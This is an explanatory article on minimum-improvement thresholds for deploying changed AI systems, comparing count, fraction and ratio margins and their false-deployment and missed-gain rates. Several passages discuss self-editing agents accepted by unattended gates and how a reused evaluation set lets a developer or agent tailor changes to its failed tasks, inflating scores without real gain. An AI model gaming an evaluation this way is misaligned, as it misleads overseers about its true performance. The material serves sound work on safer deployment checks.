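# Minimum-improvement thresholds for deploying AI system changes: fixed counts, fixed fractions and their error rates

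## What a deployment gate decides and how it can go wrong

A deployment gate is a rule for deciding whether a changed AI system, the candidate, replaces the one in use, the incumbent. The change may be a reworded prompt, new code around a language model, an extra tool or a retrained model. A team runs both systems on a set of test tasks, the evaluation set, and applies the gate to the results. Many gates require the candidate's score to exceed the incumbent's by at least a set amount, the margin. A wider margin rejects more bad changes but also more good ones.

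The choice of rule matters most where no person reviews each change. Some agents built on language models now rewrite their own prompts and code, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes loops that apply one acceptance rule hundreds of times, unattended. The gate decides only whether a candidate replaces the current system. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, separates this decision from the earlier one to build a candidate at all. By the time the gate applies, the team has already paid for the training, so rejecting the candidate does not save that money.

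### One decision on 100 tasks

Suppose an incumbent and a candidate attempt the same 100 tasks, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Every task falls into one of four cells.

| | Incumbent solves it | Incumbent fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate solves it** | 54 | 10 |
| **Candidate fails it** | 6 | 30 |

The incumbent solves 60 of the 100 tasks and the candidate solves 64. Their results differ on 16 tasks: the candidate solves 10 that the incumbent fails, and fails 6 that the incumbent solves. Net wins are the number of tasks only the candidate solves minus the number only the incumbent solves, here 10 − 6 = 4. Net wins divided by the total number of tasks give the gain in score, here 4 percentage points. The discordance rate is the share of tasks on which the results differ, here 16%.

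The other 84 tasks don't help show which system is better, because a shared success or failure changes both scores equally. If both systems had solved the 30 tasks that both now fail, the scores would be 90 and 94, and the gap would still be 4. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a similar case with 20 tasks, where a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the 9 tasks on which the methods differ.

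The net count of wins hides the six broken tasks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present *SAGE*, a gate for agents that edit their own written skills. They point out that a change raises the average if it fixes just one more task than it breaks, however many it breaks. Some gates therefore limit breakage separately. The gate in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), built for agents in credit pipelines, rejects any candidate that gets wrong more than 0.5% of the cases the incumbent gets right.

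### False deployments and missed gains

A gate works from measured results, but the team cares about the true gain, which is the difference in success rate over all tasks of the kind the system will handle in use. A false deployment is the acceptance of a change that brings no true gain, and a missed gain is the rejection of a true improvement.

A false deployment can be useless, with no true effect on performance, or harmful, with a true loss. ZayxShawn counts "false commits" (a true change of zero or below) and "harmful commits" (below zero) separately. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a gate for updates to predictive models, counts a useless change as an error because replacing a model carries cost and risk even when the new one is no better. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, allow for a stricter standard, in which the team sets a smallest worthwhile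 improvement and every accepted change at or below it counts as false, even if it helps a little.

A margin can guard against luck in the measurement, and it can also screen out gains that are real but too small to justify a replacement. *BRIDGE* uses a statistical bound for the first purpose and a margin for the second. A simpler gate has to use one number for both, even though a larger evaluation set reduces the luck without changing how large a gain is needed to justify a replacement.

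### Count, fraction and ratio margins

A gate with no margin accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, so it requires at least one net win. *TAME* (2026) calls this rule keep-if-better, and ZayxShawn and others call it greedy. A strict gate rejects ties, but the gate in *CARE* (2026), for customer-service agents, accepts an equal offline score and then requires an online comparison with the incumbent and human approval.

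Margins come in three kinds:

- A count margin is a fixed number of tasks, whatever the size of the evaluation set.
- A fraction margin is a fixed share of the evaluation set, which amounts to a number of percentage points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a common production requirement of this kind, a win of at least 2 points.
- A ratio margin is a percentage of the incumbent's score.

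The table below shows what each threshold requires when its number is 5. The last column assumes a set ten times larger on which the incumbent still solves 60%.

| Gate | Candidate must solve, of 100 tasks (incumbent: 60) | Candidate must solve, of 1,000 tasks (incumbent: 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 61 | 601 |
| Count margin of 5 tasks | 65 | 605 |
| Fraction margin of 5% of the set | 65 | 650 |
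| Ratio margin of 5% of the old score | 63 | 630 |

The candidate with 64 solved tasks passes keep-if-better and the ratio margin but fails the count and fraction margins. The count and fraction margins agree in the middle column only because the set has 100 tasks. On 1,000 tasks, the fraction margin requires ten times as many net wins as the count margin.

The words "absolute" and "relative" have different meanings in different contexts, so "a 5% improvement" is ambiguous unless it is clear what the 5% is a percentage of. In discussions of how a margin should scale with the evaluation set, an absolute margin is a fixed count of tasks and a relative margin is a fixed fraction of the set. Much software uses the words differently. MLflow, a toolkit for managing machine-learning models, adds its minimum absolute change to the old score and multiplies the old score by one plus its minimum relative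 change, which is a percentage. MLflow's "absolute" margin is therefore a fraction margin when the score is a success rate, and its "relative" margin is a ratio margin. The comments in MLflow's own code example swap the two. The model-analysis tools of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also use "absolute" for a difference between scores, but they use "relative" for the new score divided by the old, so a ratio margin of 5% appears as 1.05.

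### Sampling error, significance and power

The 100 tasks are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. As Executive Gov summarizes it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, adds that without such a population there is nothing to test, because the gap on these exact tasks is then simply a fact.

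Another draw of 100 tasks would give a different number of net wins. This variation is sampling error, and its standard deviation is roughly how far a single result tends to land from the long-run average. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right has a standard deviation of 5 correct answers, so a rival with 52 is not reliably better. Language models add further variation because the same model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Averaging several attempts per task reduces this added variation, but reducing the variation from the draw of tasks requires more tasks.

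Running both systems on the same tasks also reduces the noise in the comparison. Wang compares using separate tasks to giving two students exam papers from different years, where the better mark may only reflect an easier paper. In the example, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 tasks with separate sets of 100 tasks, but about 4 with shared tasks. If the candidate has no true gain, each of the 16 discordant tasks works like a fair coin toss that adds or subtracts one, so the standard deviation is √16 = 4. The measured gain of 4 net wins is therefore one standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because 16 fair tosses give 10 or more heads (at least 4 net wins) 23% of the time.

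A significance level is the highest chance of accepting a candidate with no true gain that the team will tolerate, usually 5%. With 16 discordant tasks, a candidate must win at least 12 to pass at the 5% level. Power is the chance that the gate accepts a true improvement of a given size. Suppose the candidate's true win rate on discordant tasks is 62.5%, which at this discordance rate is a true gain of 4 points. The test at the 5% level would accept it only 22% of the time. Miller uses the textbook terms Type I errors for false deployments of useless changes and Type II errors for missed gains.

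The same number of net wins can be stronger or weaker evidence of improvement, depending on how many tasks are discordant. If the candidate has no true gain, a result at least as good as 4 wins and no losses occurs 6% of the time with 4 discordant tasks. A result at least as good as 22 wins and 18 losses occurs 32% of the time with 40 discordant tasks. Both results are 4 net wins, so they either both pass or both fail a margin set in tasks or points. The credit-pipeline gate avoids this by replacing the fixed margin with a statistical one that widens as the number of discordant cases grows.

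The same coin-toss arithmetic shows why useless and harmful changes need separate treatment. The next table gives the chance of acceptance for three candidates, each with 16 discordant tasks out of 100. (With 16 discordant tasks net wins are always even, so a margin of 5 in practice requires 6, or 11 wins against 5 losses.)

| True effect of the candidate | Keep-if-better accepts | Count margin of 5 accepts |
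|---|---|---|
| Loss of 4 points (harmful) | 10% | 1% |
| None (useless) | 40% | 11% |
| Gain of 4 points | 78% | 41% |

The margin blocks about nine in ten of the harmful changes that keep-if-better would accept, but only about three in four of the useless ones, because a harmful change needs enough luck to offset its true loss as well as clear the margin. The margin also blocks nearly half of the good changes that keep-if-better would accept (bottom row).

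These error rates are per candidate. The share of accepted changes that are useless also depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are useless and 20 bring a true gain of 4 points. Keep-if-better accepts about 32 useless candidates and 16 good ones, so two thirds of the changes it accepts are useless. With the margin of 5, the gate accepts about 8 of each. The margin cuts the chance of accepting a useless candidate to 11%, but about half of the accepted changes are still useless because useless candidates were so common to begin with.

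### Why a reused evaluation set flatters candidates

These figures all apply to a gate that judges one candidate, chosen and designed without using the evaluation set. In practice, teams use the same set repeatedly. Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of false acceptances in such a process, two of which would operate even if every decision used fresh tasks.

One problem is that when a team tries several candidates and puts forward the highest scorer, it tends to pick one that was lucky on these tasks. Sunaryono calls this by its common name, the winner's curse. The measured gain of a selected candidate tends to exceed its true gain, and the excess can grow with the number of candidates tried. Acceptance is also a form of selection. In the example, a candidate with zero true gain that passes the keep-if-better rule shows an average measured gain of 3.9 tasks.

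Repetition is another source of error. Each decision has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. If a team tests ten useless candidates in a row, using new tasks each time, and 16 of every 100 tasks are discordant, the keep-if-better rule accepts four of the candidates on average.

Reusing the test set also lets a developer, or an agent that edits itself, see which tasks failed and write the next change to fix them. The change may solve five of these tasks and do nothing for the thousands of similar ones outside the set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after each score on the same hidden data. After the first adjustment, the model depends on the test data, and the score can keep rising while true performance does not improve. Hardt sees the same danger in a benchmark that a company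 uses to test changes before deployment. A margin is poor protection against it because the margin is calculated as if the discordant tasks were coin tosses, and their results are not random when the change was written to fix those tasks.

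## Fixed counts and fixed fractions as the evaluation set grows

A margin of 5 tasks and a margin of 5% are the same only on a set of 100 tasks, and their error rates move in opposite directions as the set grows. This happens because of how the mean and spread of net wins depend on the number of tasks.

### The mean and spread of net wins

Let n be the number of tasks, q the discordance rate and d the true difference in success rate between candidate and incumbent. Each task adds one net win with probability (q + d)/2, subtracts one with probability (q − d)/2, and otherwise changes nothing, so its average contribution is d. The squared contribution is 1 on a discordant task and 0 on any other, so it averages q, and the variance per task is q − d². Over n independent tasks, net wins have mean nd and variance n(q − d²). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*,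 use the same variance to model systems that rewrite their own instructions.

The d² term hardly matters for realistic changes. With q = 20% and a true gain of 3 points, the variance per task is 0.1991 instead of 0.2. The standard deviation of net wins is therefore close to √(nq), or 4.5 tasks on a set of 100 and 17.9 on a set of 1,600.

Going from 100 to 1,600 tasks multiplies the expected net wins by 16 but their standard deviation by only 4. A fixed margin of 5 tasks therefore shrinks from 1.1 standard deviations to 0.3, while a fixed margin of 5% rises from 5 tasks to 80, or from 1.1 standard deviations to 4.5. To keep the same chance of accepting a useless change, the margin must stay the same number of standard deviations above zero, so the count must grow with the square root of the number of tasks. Quadrupling the set doubles the required count and halves the required fraction.

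This analysis assumes a single candidate that nobody tuned on these tasks. It also excludes the extra noise from repeated runs and infrastructure, which a later section covers.

### Error rates at four set sizes

The next table gives the chance that each gate accepts a candidate when 20% of tasks are discordant. The count margin always requires 5 net wins, while the fraction margin requires 2, 5, 20 and 80 as the evaluation set grows.

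| True effect | Gate | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 points | Count margin of 5 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 2% |
| Loss of 2 points | Fraction margin of 5% | 18% | 7% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| None | Count margin of 5 | 2% | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| None | Fraction margin of 5% | 25% | 16% | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
| Gain of 3 points | Count margin of 5 | 5% | 37% | 80% | 99% |
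| Gain of 3 points | Fraction margin of 5% | 36% | 37% | 20% | 4% |

These figures account for net wins being whole numbers of tasks. A normal approximation would be simpler, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such approximations usually understate the uncertainty on sets of fewer than a few hundred items. On 25 tasks, the plain normal approximation gives the useless change a 19% chance of passing the fraction margin, but the actual chance is 25%. Most of that error comes from treating whole tasks as continuous, and measuring from half a task below the threshold removes nearly all of it.

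With a fixed count margin, the gate accepts useless changes more often as the evaluation set grows. On a very large set, a margin of 5 tasks is negligible next to the noise, so the gate in effect checks only whether net wins are positive. It then accepts every real gain, rejects every real loss and accepts about half of the changes that have no effect. Keep-if-better, which ZayxShawn describes as the overwhelmingly common practice, is a count margin of one task. It accepts a useless change 41% of the time on 25 tasks and 49% of the time on 1,600.

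With a fixed-fraction margin, the true gain at which a candidate has about an even chance of acceptance moves from zero to f, the required fraction. On a very large set, the rule accepts every candidate whose true gain is above f and rejects every candidate below it, including those with real gains. The candidate with a true gain of 3 points has a 37% chance of acceptance on 100 tasks but only 4% on 1,600, so adding test data makes this real improvement much less likely to be accepted. More data helps when the true gain is well above the margin. A candidate with a true gain of 8 points passes the same threshold 59% of the time on 25 tasks, 79% on 100, 92% on 400 and 99.7% on 1,600.

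With a fixed count margin, the acceptance rate for harmful changes rises before it falls as the evaluation set grows. On 25 tasks, a candidate with a true loss of 2 points rarely gets 5 net wins, because only about 5 tasks are discordant. As the set grows, the noise at first grows faster than the expected loss. The acceptance rate peaks at about 9% near 225 tasks, where the expected net loss is about as large as the margin. For a true loss of half a point, the peak is about 25%, near 900 tasks. A team that enlarges its evaluation set from 25 tasks to 200 and keeps the old count will accept more harmful changes of either size.

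### Two examples on large sets

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, report real results that show how both margins behave on a large set, although their own gate uses neither. They trained an image classifier, then compared each further-trained candidate with its incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses. Its 2,987 net wins, or 11.9 percentage points, would easily pass either margin (5% of the draws is 1,250).

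The second candidate had 401 wins and 405 losses on the 25,000 draws. On a separate set of 12,804 images, it had 224 wins and 219 losses, or 5 net wins. A count margin of 5 would have rejected this candidate on the larger sample and accepted it on the smaller one, while a fraction margin of 5% would have rejected it on both. Wu and colleagues instead used an exact test on the discordant images as their gate, which accepted the first candidate and rejected the second.

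*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has a similar case. Singh compressed the same language model by two methods and ran both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems, averaging the results over five random samples of the data used to calibrate the compression. On 9.1% of the problems, only the first version was right, and on 8.5%, only the second was. The gap is about 6 problems, enough to meet a count margin of 5, but the standard deviation of the gap at this discordance rate is about 13 problems. Changing only the calibration sample was enough to reverse which version came out ahead.

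The two margins guard against different failures. A count margin makes it unlikely that a useless change is deployed by luck on a small set. Even if a useless candidate has only 5 discordant tasks, it wins all of them just 3% of the time. With 20% discordance, a margin of 5 tasks keeps the false deployment rate for useless changes below 5% only on sets of up to about 37 tasks, while a 5% margin does so only above about 220 tasks. On a large set, a fraction margin is mainly useful for rejecting gains too small to justify a replacement. Its value needs to be chosen for that purpose, because on 1,600 tasks a 5% margin rejects gains far larger than luck could explain.

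### Holding the error rate constant

A gate that is meant to accept at most 5% of useless changes needs a count of about 1.645√(qn), plus half a task, rounded up. The number 1.645 is how many standard deviations above the mean leave 5% of a normal curve. In Hu and Tang's notation, a test at a fixed significance level uses the same kind of threshold, a constant multiplied by the standard error of the measured gain. With q = 20%, the smallest counts that meet the target are these:

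| Tasks | Net wins required | Share of the set | Useless change accepted | Gain of 3 points accepted | Loss of 2 points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 20% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 400 | 16 | 4% | 4% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 30 | 1.9% | 5% | 85% | 0.03% |

With this gate, more data helps with both kinds of error. The required count rises as the set grows, but it falls towards zero as a share of the set, so any true gain eventually passes. On small sets, however, the gate misses many true gains. With 100 tasks, it rejects a true gain of 3 points 84% of the time, and any margin that lowers this rate lets more useless changes through.

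The smallest difference a test set can reliably detect also shrinks with the square root of the set's size. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items in its main set and about 26 in each language. If two systems disagree on 6% of items, a test at the 1% level with 80% power can detect a difference of 4.7 points on the full set and 16.4 points within one language. The full set is about 12.4 times larger, and the difference it can detect is about 3.5 times smaller, which matches the square root of 12.4.

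A team can avoid estimating the discordance rate by using a bound that holds for any value of it. Wu and colleagues give such a bound for paired scores, which requires the average measured gain to exceed √(2 log(1/α)/n), where α is the tolerated chance of a false deployment and the logarithm is natural. At α = 5% this requires 25 net wins on 100 tasks, 49 on 400 and 98 on 1,600. The count again doubles when the set quadruples, but it is about three times as large as in the table. The bound must hold even if the two systems disagree on every task, so it is much stricter than necessary when they disagree on a fifth of them.

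Square-root scaling keeps the error rate for useless changes constant. A margin derived instead from costs and the record of past changes need not scale this way, as a later section shows.

### What a higher or lower discordance rate does

The tables so far fix q at 20%, but real comparisons vary widely. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. The median discordance rate was 12%, and the middle half ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. Agents that edit themselves can differ more from their earlier versions. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), one edit turned 15.5% of paired attempts from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. The discordance rate was about 27%, and the net gain was 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues' second candidate disagreed with its incumbent on only 3.2% of draws.

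For a useless change, the noise depends almost entirely on nq, the expected number of discordant tasks. So a set of 400 tasks with 5% discordance behaves much like a set of 100 with 20%, if the gate requires the same number of net wins. The next table uses 100 tasks and a margin of 5 net wins, so it applies to both the count margin and the fraction margin.

| True effect | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 40% |
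|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 points | 0.1% | 7% | 15% |
| None | 2% | 16% | 24% |
| Gain of 3 points | 24% | 37% | 41% |

A fixed margin of either kind is much more lenient towards candidates that change many task results. A large rewrite with no true effect is about eleven times as likely to pass as a small tweak with none. Over many decisions this would favour large rewrites, even if they were no better on average than small ones. On 400 tasks, keeping the chance of deploying a useless change at 5% takes 7 net wins at the 3.2% discordance of Wu's second candidate, 12 at Singh's median and 18 at the embodied agent's 27%.

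A smaller measured gain can be stronger evidence of improvement than a larger one if fewer results are discordant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares changes to systems that answer questions about long videos. Changes to the evidence given to the model had discordance rates of 2.5% to 7.5%, much lower than the rates for changes to how the system picks video frames. A 3.0-point gain from added evidence was therefore stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions. On the 45 tasks of *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle permissions, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power rises from 18.5 points when 10 tasks are discordant to 42.4 points when all 45 are.

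Net wins cannot exceed the number of discordant tasks, so a candidate that differs from its incumbent on 3.2% of tasks cannot pass a 5% margin even if it wins all of them. A fraction margin above the typical discordance rate therefore rejects small edits regardless of their quality.

*Prompt2Skill* (2026) refines written instructions for agents. Like the credit-pipeline gate, its gate accounts for discordance. It scales the difference between wins and losses by the number of discordant tasks. The threshold of 1 is lenient, and the paper describes it as a screening threshold for one candidate at a time, distinct from the usual 5% criterion.

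### Rounding on small sets

Because net wins are whole numbers, a fraction margin on a small set is equivalent to a count margin, rounded up to a whole number of tasks. On 25 tasks, 5% is 1.25 tasks, so the candidate needs 2 net wins, which is 8%. On 20 tasks or fewer, 5% is at most one task, so the gate is the same as keep-if-better.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses sets this small, limiting its validation pools to between 12 and 30 examples because labelling more is expensive. A 5% margin would require 1 net win on pools of up to 20 examples and 2 on pools of 21 to 30. *IF-MAP* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of several cooperating agents, uses a threshold of half a percentage point in its acceptance rule. With right-or-wrong scoring, half a point is less than one task on any set of fewer than 200. On such sets, the threshold allows no lost tasks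 if it is a tolerated loss, and requires no more than keep-if-better if it is a required gain.

The choice between "at least" and "more than" also matters. *HERO* (2026), which optimizes prompts for writing programs, measures net fixes per evaluated task and requires the result to be more than its margin. Suppose the margin is 5% and the set has 20 tasks. "At least 5%" then requires 1 net win, and "more than 5%" requires 2. With 20% discordance, a useless change passes the "at least" rule 40% of the time and the "more than" rule 22% of the time. On 100 tasks the rates are 16% and 11%, and on large sets the wording hardly matters.

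Tolerated losses also round to whole tasks. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. The gate allows a loss of up to 0.025 on recent batches of 40 tasks, which is exactly one task. The same threshold would permit no loss on a batch of 39, where one task is 2.6%, and a loss of two tasks on a batch of 80. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.75 − 0.725 comes out slightly above 0.025, so software that compares the two scores directly can reject a candidate that lost exactly the one task permitted. Comparing whole numbers of tasks avoids this.

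Like a fraction margin, a limit on losses (a non-inferiority margin) is error-prone on small evaluation sets, but it errs by blocking harmless changes. NVIDIA's documentation for its evaluation tool gives example release rules that block a model if it loses more than 1 point on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, or more than 1.5 points on HumanEval, a programming test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 1.5-point limit allows 2 net losses and blocks the release at 3. If the candidate and the current model disagree on 10% of problems, a candidate with no true effect breaks this limit 27% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, the same kind of candidate breaks the tighter 1-point limit about 3 times in 10,000.

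### Requiring both a count and a fraction

Since a count margin works best on small sets and a fraction margin on large ones, a team may want to require an improvement of at least k tasks and at least a fraction f of the set. The larger requirement then sets the threshold. With k = 5 and f = 5%, that is the count below 100 tasks and the fraction above. On the four set sizes in the first table, a useless change passes 2%, 16%, 1.5% and under 0.001% of the time, which is the lower of the two original rates in each column.

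The rule is weakest at the set size where the two requirements meet, n = k/f. There the margin is only √(kf/q) standard deviations above zero, or 1.1 in this example, which produces the 16%. To keep false deployments of useless changes at 5% or less on every set size, kf must be at least about 2.7 times the discordance rate q. With f = 5% and q = 20%, k must be at least 12 (after allowing for whole tasks), which moves the weakest point to 240 tasks.

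Requiring both a count and a fraction reduces false deployments but misses many real gains. Under the rule "at least 12 tasks and at least 5%", a true gain of 3 points never has more than about a 27% chance of passing, at any set size. The count is the stricter requirement on fewer than 240 tasks, and the fraction is stricter on more. If the rule uses "or" instead of "and", a candidate has to meet only the smaller requirement. The false deployment rate at each size is then the higher of the two requirements' rates, 25% on 25 tasks and 40% on 1,600.

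A better combination replaces the fixed count with the square-root count and keeps the fraction only to screen out gains too small to matter. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 1 point and q is 20%, the square-root count is the stricter requirement up to about 5,400 tasks, after which the 1% floor is stricter. On 1,600 tasks this rule requires 30 net wins, and the candidate with a true gain of 3 points still has an 85% chance of passing. *StraTune* (2026), a method for revising agents' written skills, has a similar gate, which requires a minimum gain on the validation set and also applies a bound computed from the results on individual tasks.

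Other gates require improvement and also limit damage. Wang and colleagues require that wins outnumber losses after each loss is multiplied by a penalty of at least 1, that an exact test on the discordant tasks support the gain, and that the candidate break no more than a set share of the tasks the incumbent solves. With a penalty of 2, a candidate with 10 losses needs at least 21 wins to meet the first requirement.

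The gate of Jiang and colleagues has a weaker requirement for improvement. The candidate must at least tie the incumbent on the current batch of 40 tasks, and it may lose at most one net task on each of the two previous batches. At 20% discordance, a useless change would pass the first condition 57% of the time and all the conditions about 28% of the time, so the limits on previous batches reject about half of the useless changes that pass the first condition. A change with a true gain of 3 points would pass all the conditions about half the time, and one with a true loss of 2 points would pass about 16% of the time. The real pass rates on the current batch are probably higher, because the system writes each change in response to failures on that batch. As a later check, Jiang and colleagues compare the accepted versions with one another on a separate validation set.

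Each added condition can only lower the acceptance rate, for good changes as well as bad ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, using agents in a simulated trading environment. Adding requirements for improvement and against regression cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

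## Margins measured against the old system's score

Count and fraction margins require the same gain whether the old system solves 20% of the tasks or 95%, but a ratio margin requires a larger gain when the old system scores higher. If the old system solves a share p of the tasks and the ratio margin is r, the new system must improve on that share by at least rp. The required gain therefore grows as the old system improves, while the room for improvement shrinks.

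A team can instead require the candidate to remove a share r of the incumbent's errors. This error-reduction margin requires a gain of r(1 − p), which shrinks as the incumbent improves. The next table shows both margins as net wins on 200 tasks, rounded up to whole tasks.

| Old score | Ratio margin of 5% | Error-reduction margin of 5% | Standard deviation of net wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (40 tasks) | 1 point, 2 net wins | 4 points, 8 net wins | 5.7 |
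| 60% (120 tasks) | 3 points, 6 net wins | 2 points, 4 net wins | 6.9 |
| 95% (190 tasks) | 4.75 points, 10 net wins | 0.25 points, 1 net win | 3.1 |

The last column assumes a discordance rate of p(1 − p), half the rate expected from two unrelated systems with the same score. The 20% rate used in the earlier tables can't apply here. An incumbent at 95% fails only 10 tasks and a candidate that is no better also fails about 10, so their results differ on at most about 10% of the set.

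With these standard deviations, a useless change gets enough net wins to meet the ratio margin 40% of the time when the old system scores 20%, 21% of the time when it scores 60%, and almost never when it scores 95%. For the error-reduction margin, the rate rises with the old score, from 9% to 31% to 43%. A ratio margin therefore gives little protection against luck when the old system is weak, and an error-reduction margin gives little when it is strong. Adding tasks reduces the second problem only slowly. On 5,000 tasks, removing 5% of the errors of a system that scores 95% takes 13 net wins. This is still less than one standard deviation, so a useless change passes about 21% of the time.

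The ratio margin has the opposite fault at high scores. A candidate that halves the failures of a 95% system gains 2.5 points, which is 2.6% of the old score, so a 5% ratio margin rejects it. In the table's last row, the candidate has to solve all 200 tasks. No candidate can pass if the old score is above 1/(1 + r), which is about 95.2% for a 5% margin. A run that starts at 20% can therefore accept at most 32 changes, because each one multiplies the measured score by at least 1.05. Under the error-reduction margin, a candidate can pass whenever the old score is below 100%.

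### The settings in MLflow and TensorFlow Model Analysis

The metric a team logs can determine which of the two margins it gets. MLflow's code for the min_relative_change setting divides the improvement by the metric's old value, whether higher or lower values are better. A setting of 0.05 is therefore a ratio margin when the team logs accuracy and an error-reduction margin when it logs the error rate. If the incumbent has 95% accuracy, the candidate needs 99.75% accuracy in the first case and 95.25% in the second.

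A ratio margin can't be computed when the old score is zero, because it divides by that score. MLflow then logs a warning and checks only that the candidate is better by at least 0.0000000001. For accuracy this amounts to keep-if-better, so one solved task is enough. The change in strictness is small, because a 5% ratio margin already requires only one net win when the incumbent solves between 1 and 20 tasks. For an error rate, the candidate would have to score below zero, so every candidate fails against an incumbent with no measured errors, even a candidate that also makes none.

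The code example in MLflow's documentation sets both min_relative_change and min_absolute_change (the margin in points) to 0.05 for accuracy, and a candidate must satisfy both. The relative setting is redundant there, since 5% of an accuracy can never exceed 5 points. Floating-point rounding can also distort the absolute comparison. A candidate that solves 85 of 100 tasks fails a 5-point margin against an incumbent that solves 80, because the computed value of 0.8 + 0.05 is slightly above 0.85.

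TensorFlow Model Analysis can also apply an absolute and a relative threshold together. TensorFlow's documentation calls the relative value a "relative difference", although its formula is a plain ratio of new score to old. One of its examples uses 1.01, which under the formula is a ratio margin of 1%. If the software compared the proportional change instead, 1.01 would require the candidate to more than double the old score. Entering 0.05 to require a 5% improvement is a more dangerous mistake, because under the formula a candidate with a twentieth of the old score would pass. A team can check which comparison its installed version makes by testing a candidate at 0.61 against an incumbent at 0.60, with a threshold of 1.01. The candidate passes if the software compares the ratio (1.017) and fails if it compares the proportional change (0.017).

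The tools also differ on whether a new system may score worse than the old one. MLflow rejects a negative value for either setting, so users can't set a non-inferiority margin with either. TensorFlow's documentation has an example with an absolute threshold of −0.0000000001, which accepts ties and allows for rounding error.

Neither tool's change settings account for the size of the evaluation set. MLflow's validation function passes only the thresholds and the two sets of metric values to its comparison code. TensorFlow's reference page for *tfma.GenericChangeThreshold* lists three fields: absolute, relative and direction. A team that wants a constant error rate therefore has to calculate the threshold itself and update it whenever the set changes size.

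### Rare harms

Suppose a system takes a harmful action, such as deleting a user's files, in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and a candidate does so in 2 of every 10,000. Over a million uses, the candidate would cause 200 incidents instead of 100. Its harm rate is 100% higher than the old system's, but the difference is only 0.01 percentage points.

A gate with a tolerated loss of 1 point would accept this candidate, and would also accept one with a harm rate of 1.01%, about a hundred times the old rate. A ratio margin does no better if the team applies it to the share of uses without harm, which falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, a relative loss of about 0.01%. The team has to apply the ratio to the harm rate. A limit of 5% on the relative increase would then allow at most 1.05 harms per 10,000 uses, and the candidate's true rate is well over that.

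The measured rate is unreliable when harms are this rare. On 1,000 test tasks, a system with the old harm rate has a 90% chance of showing no harm, and one with double the rate has an 82% chance. On 10,000 tasks, the expected numbers of harms are one and two. With so few incidents, the 5% limit means that the candidate may not cause more harms than the incumbent did. If incidents in the two systems are unrelated, a candidate with an unchanged harm rate breaks this limit about 35% of the time, while a candidate with double the rate satisfies it about 39% of the time. The ratio describes the harm properly, but at this sample size the gate is not much better than chance at telling the two candidates apart.

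A count limit on the same set, such as "no more than 5 extra harms", would nearly always pass a change that doubles the harm rate. A limit of zero extra harms is the same rule as the 5% ratio here, so it has the same error rates. When harms are rare, a different kind of margin can correct which changes the gate is meant to block, but the set will still contain too few incidents to identify those changes reliably.

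### Absolute and relative margins in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have argued over the same choice between absolute and relative margins for non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than an acceptable amount. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable because the new treatment may be cheaper or have fewer side effects. An absolute margin is a number of percentage points, and a relative margin is a multiple of the standard treatment's rate of bad outcomes. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a limit on its failure rate, not its success rate.

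In *A Case for Using Relative Rather Than Absolute Noninferiority Margins*, Redfors (2024) points out that when bad outcomes are rarer than the designers expected, a fixed absolute margin permits a larger proportional increase in harm. The margin also becomes easier to meet, even though having fewer events makes the estimate of that increase less precise. Trial designers therefore have an incentive to overestimate the event rate. In a review of 58 trials of coronary stents, Redfors and co-workers found that 55 used absolute margins and 77% overestimated their event rates. More than a third of the trials that met their margin would have failed the relative margin from which the designers had derived it.

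A deployment gate with a fixed margin allows a larger relative increase in failures as the incumbent improves. A tolerated loss of 1 percentage point allows 5% more failures when the incumbent fails 20% of tasks and 50% more when it fails 2%. If a candidate fails 50% more tasks than the incumbent, its chance of passing a 1,000-task test depends on the incumbent's failure rate. At 20%, the candidate would have about 100 more failures than the incumbent and almost never pass. At 2%, it would have about 10 more, exactly the limit, and pass a little over half the time.

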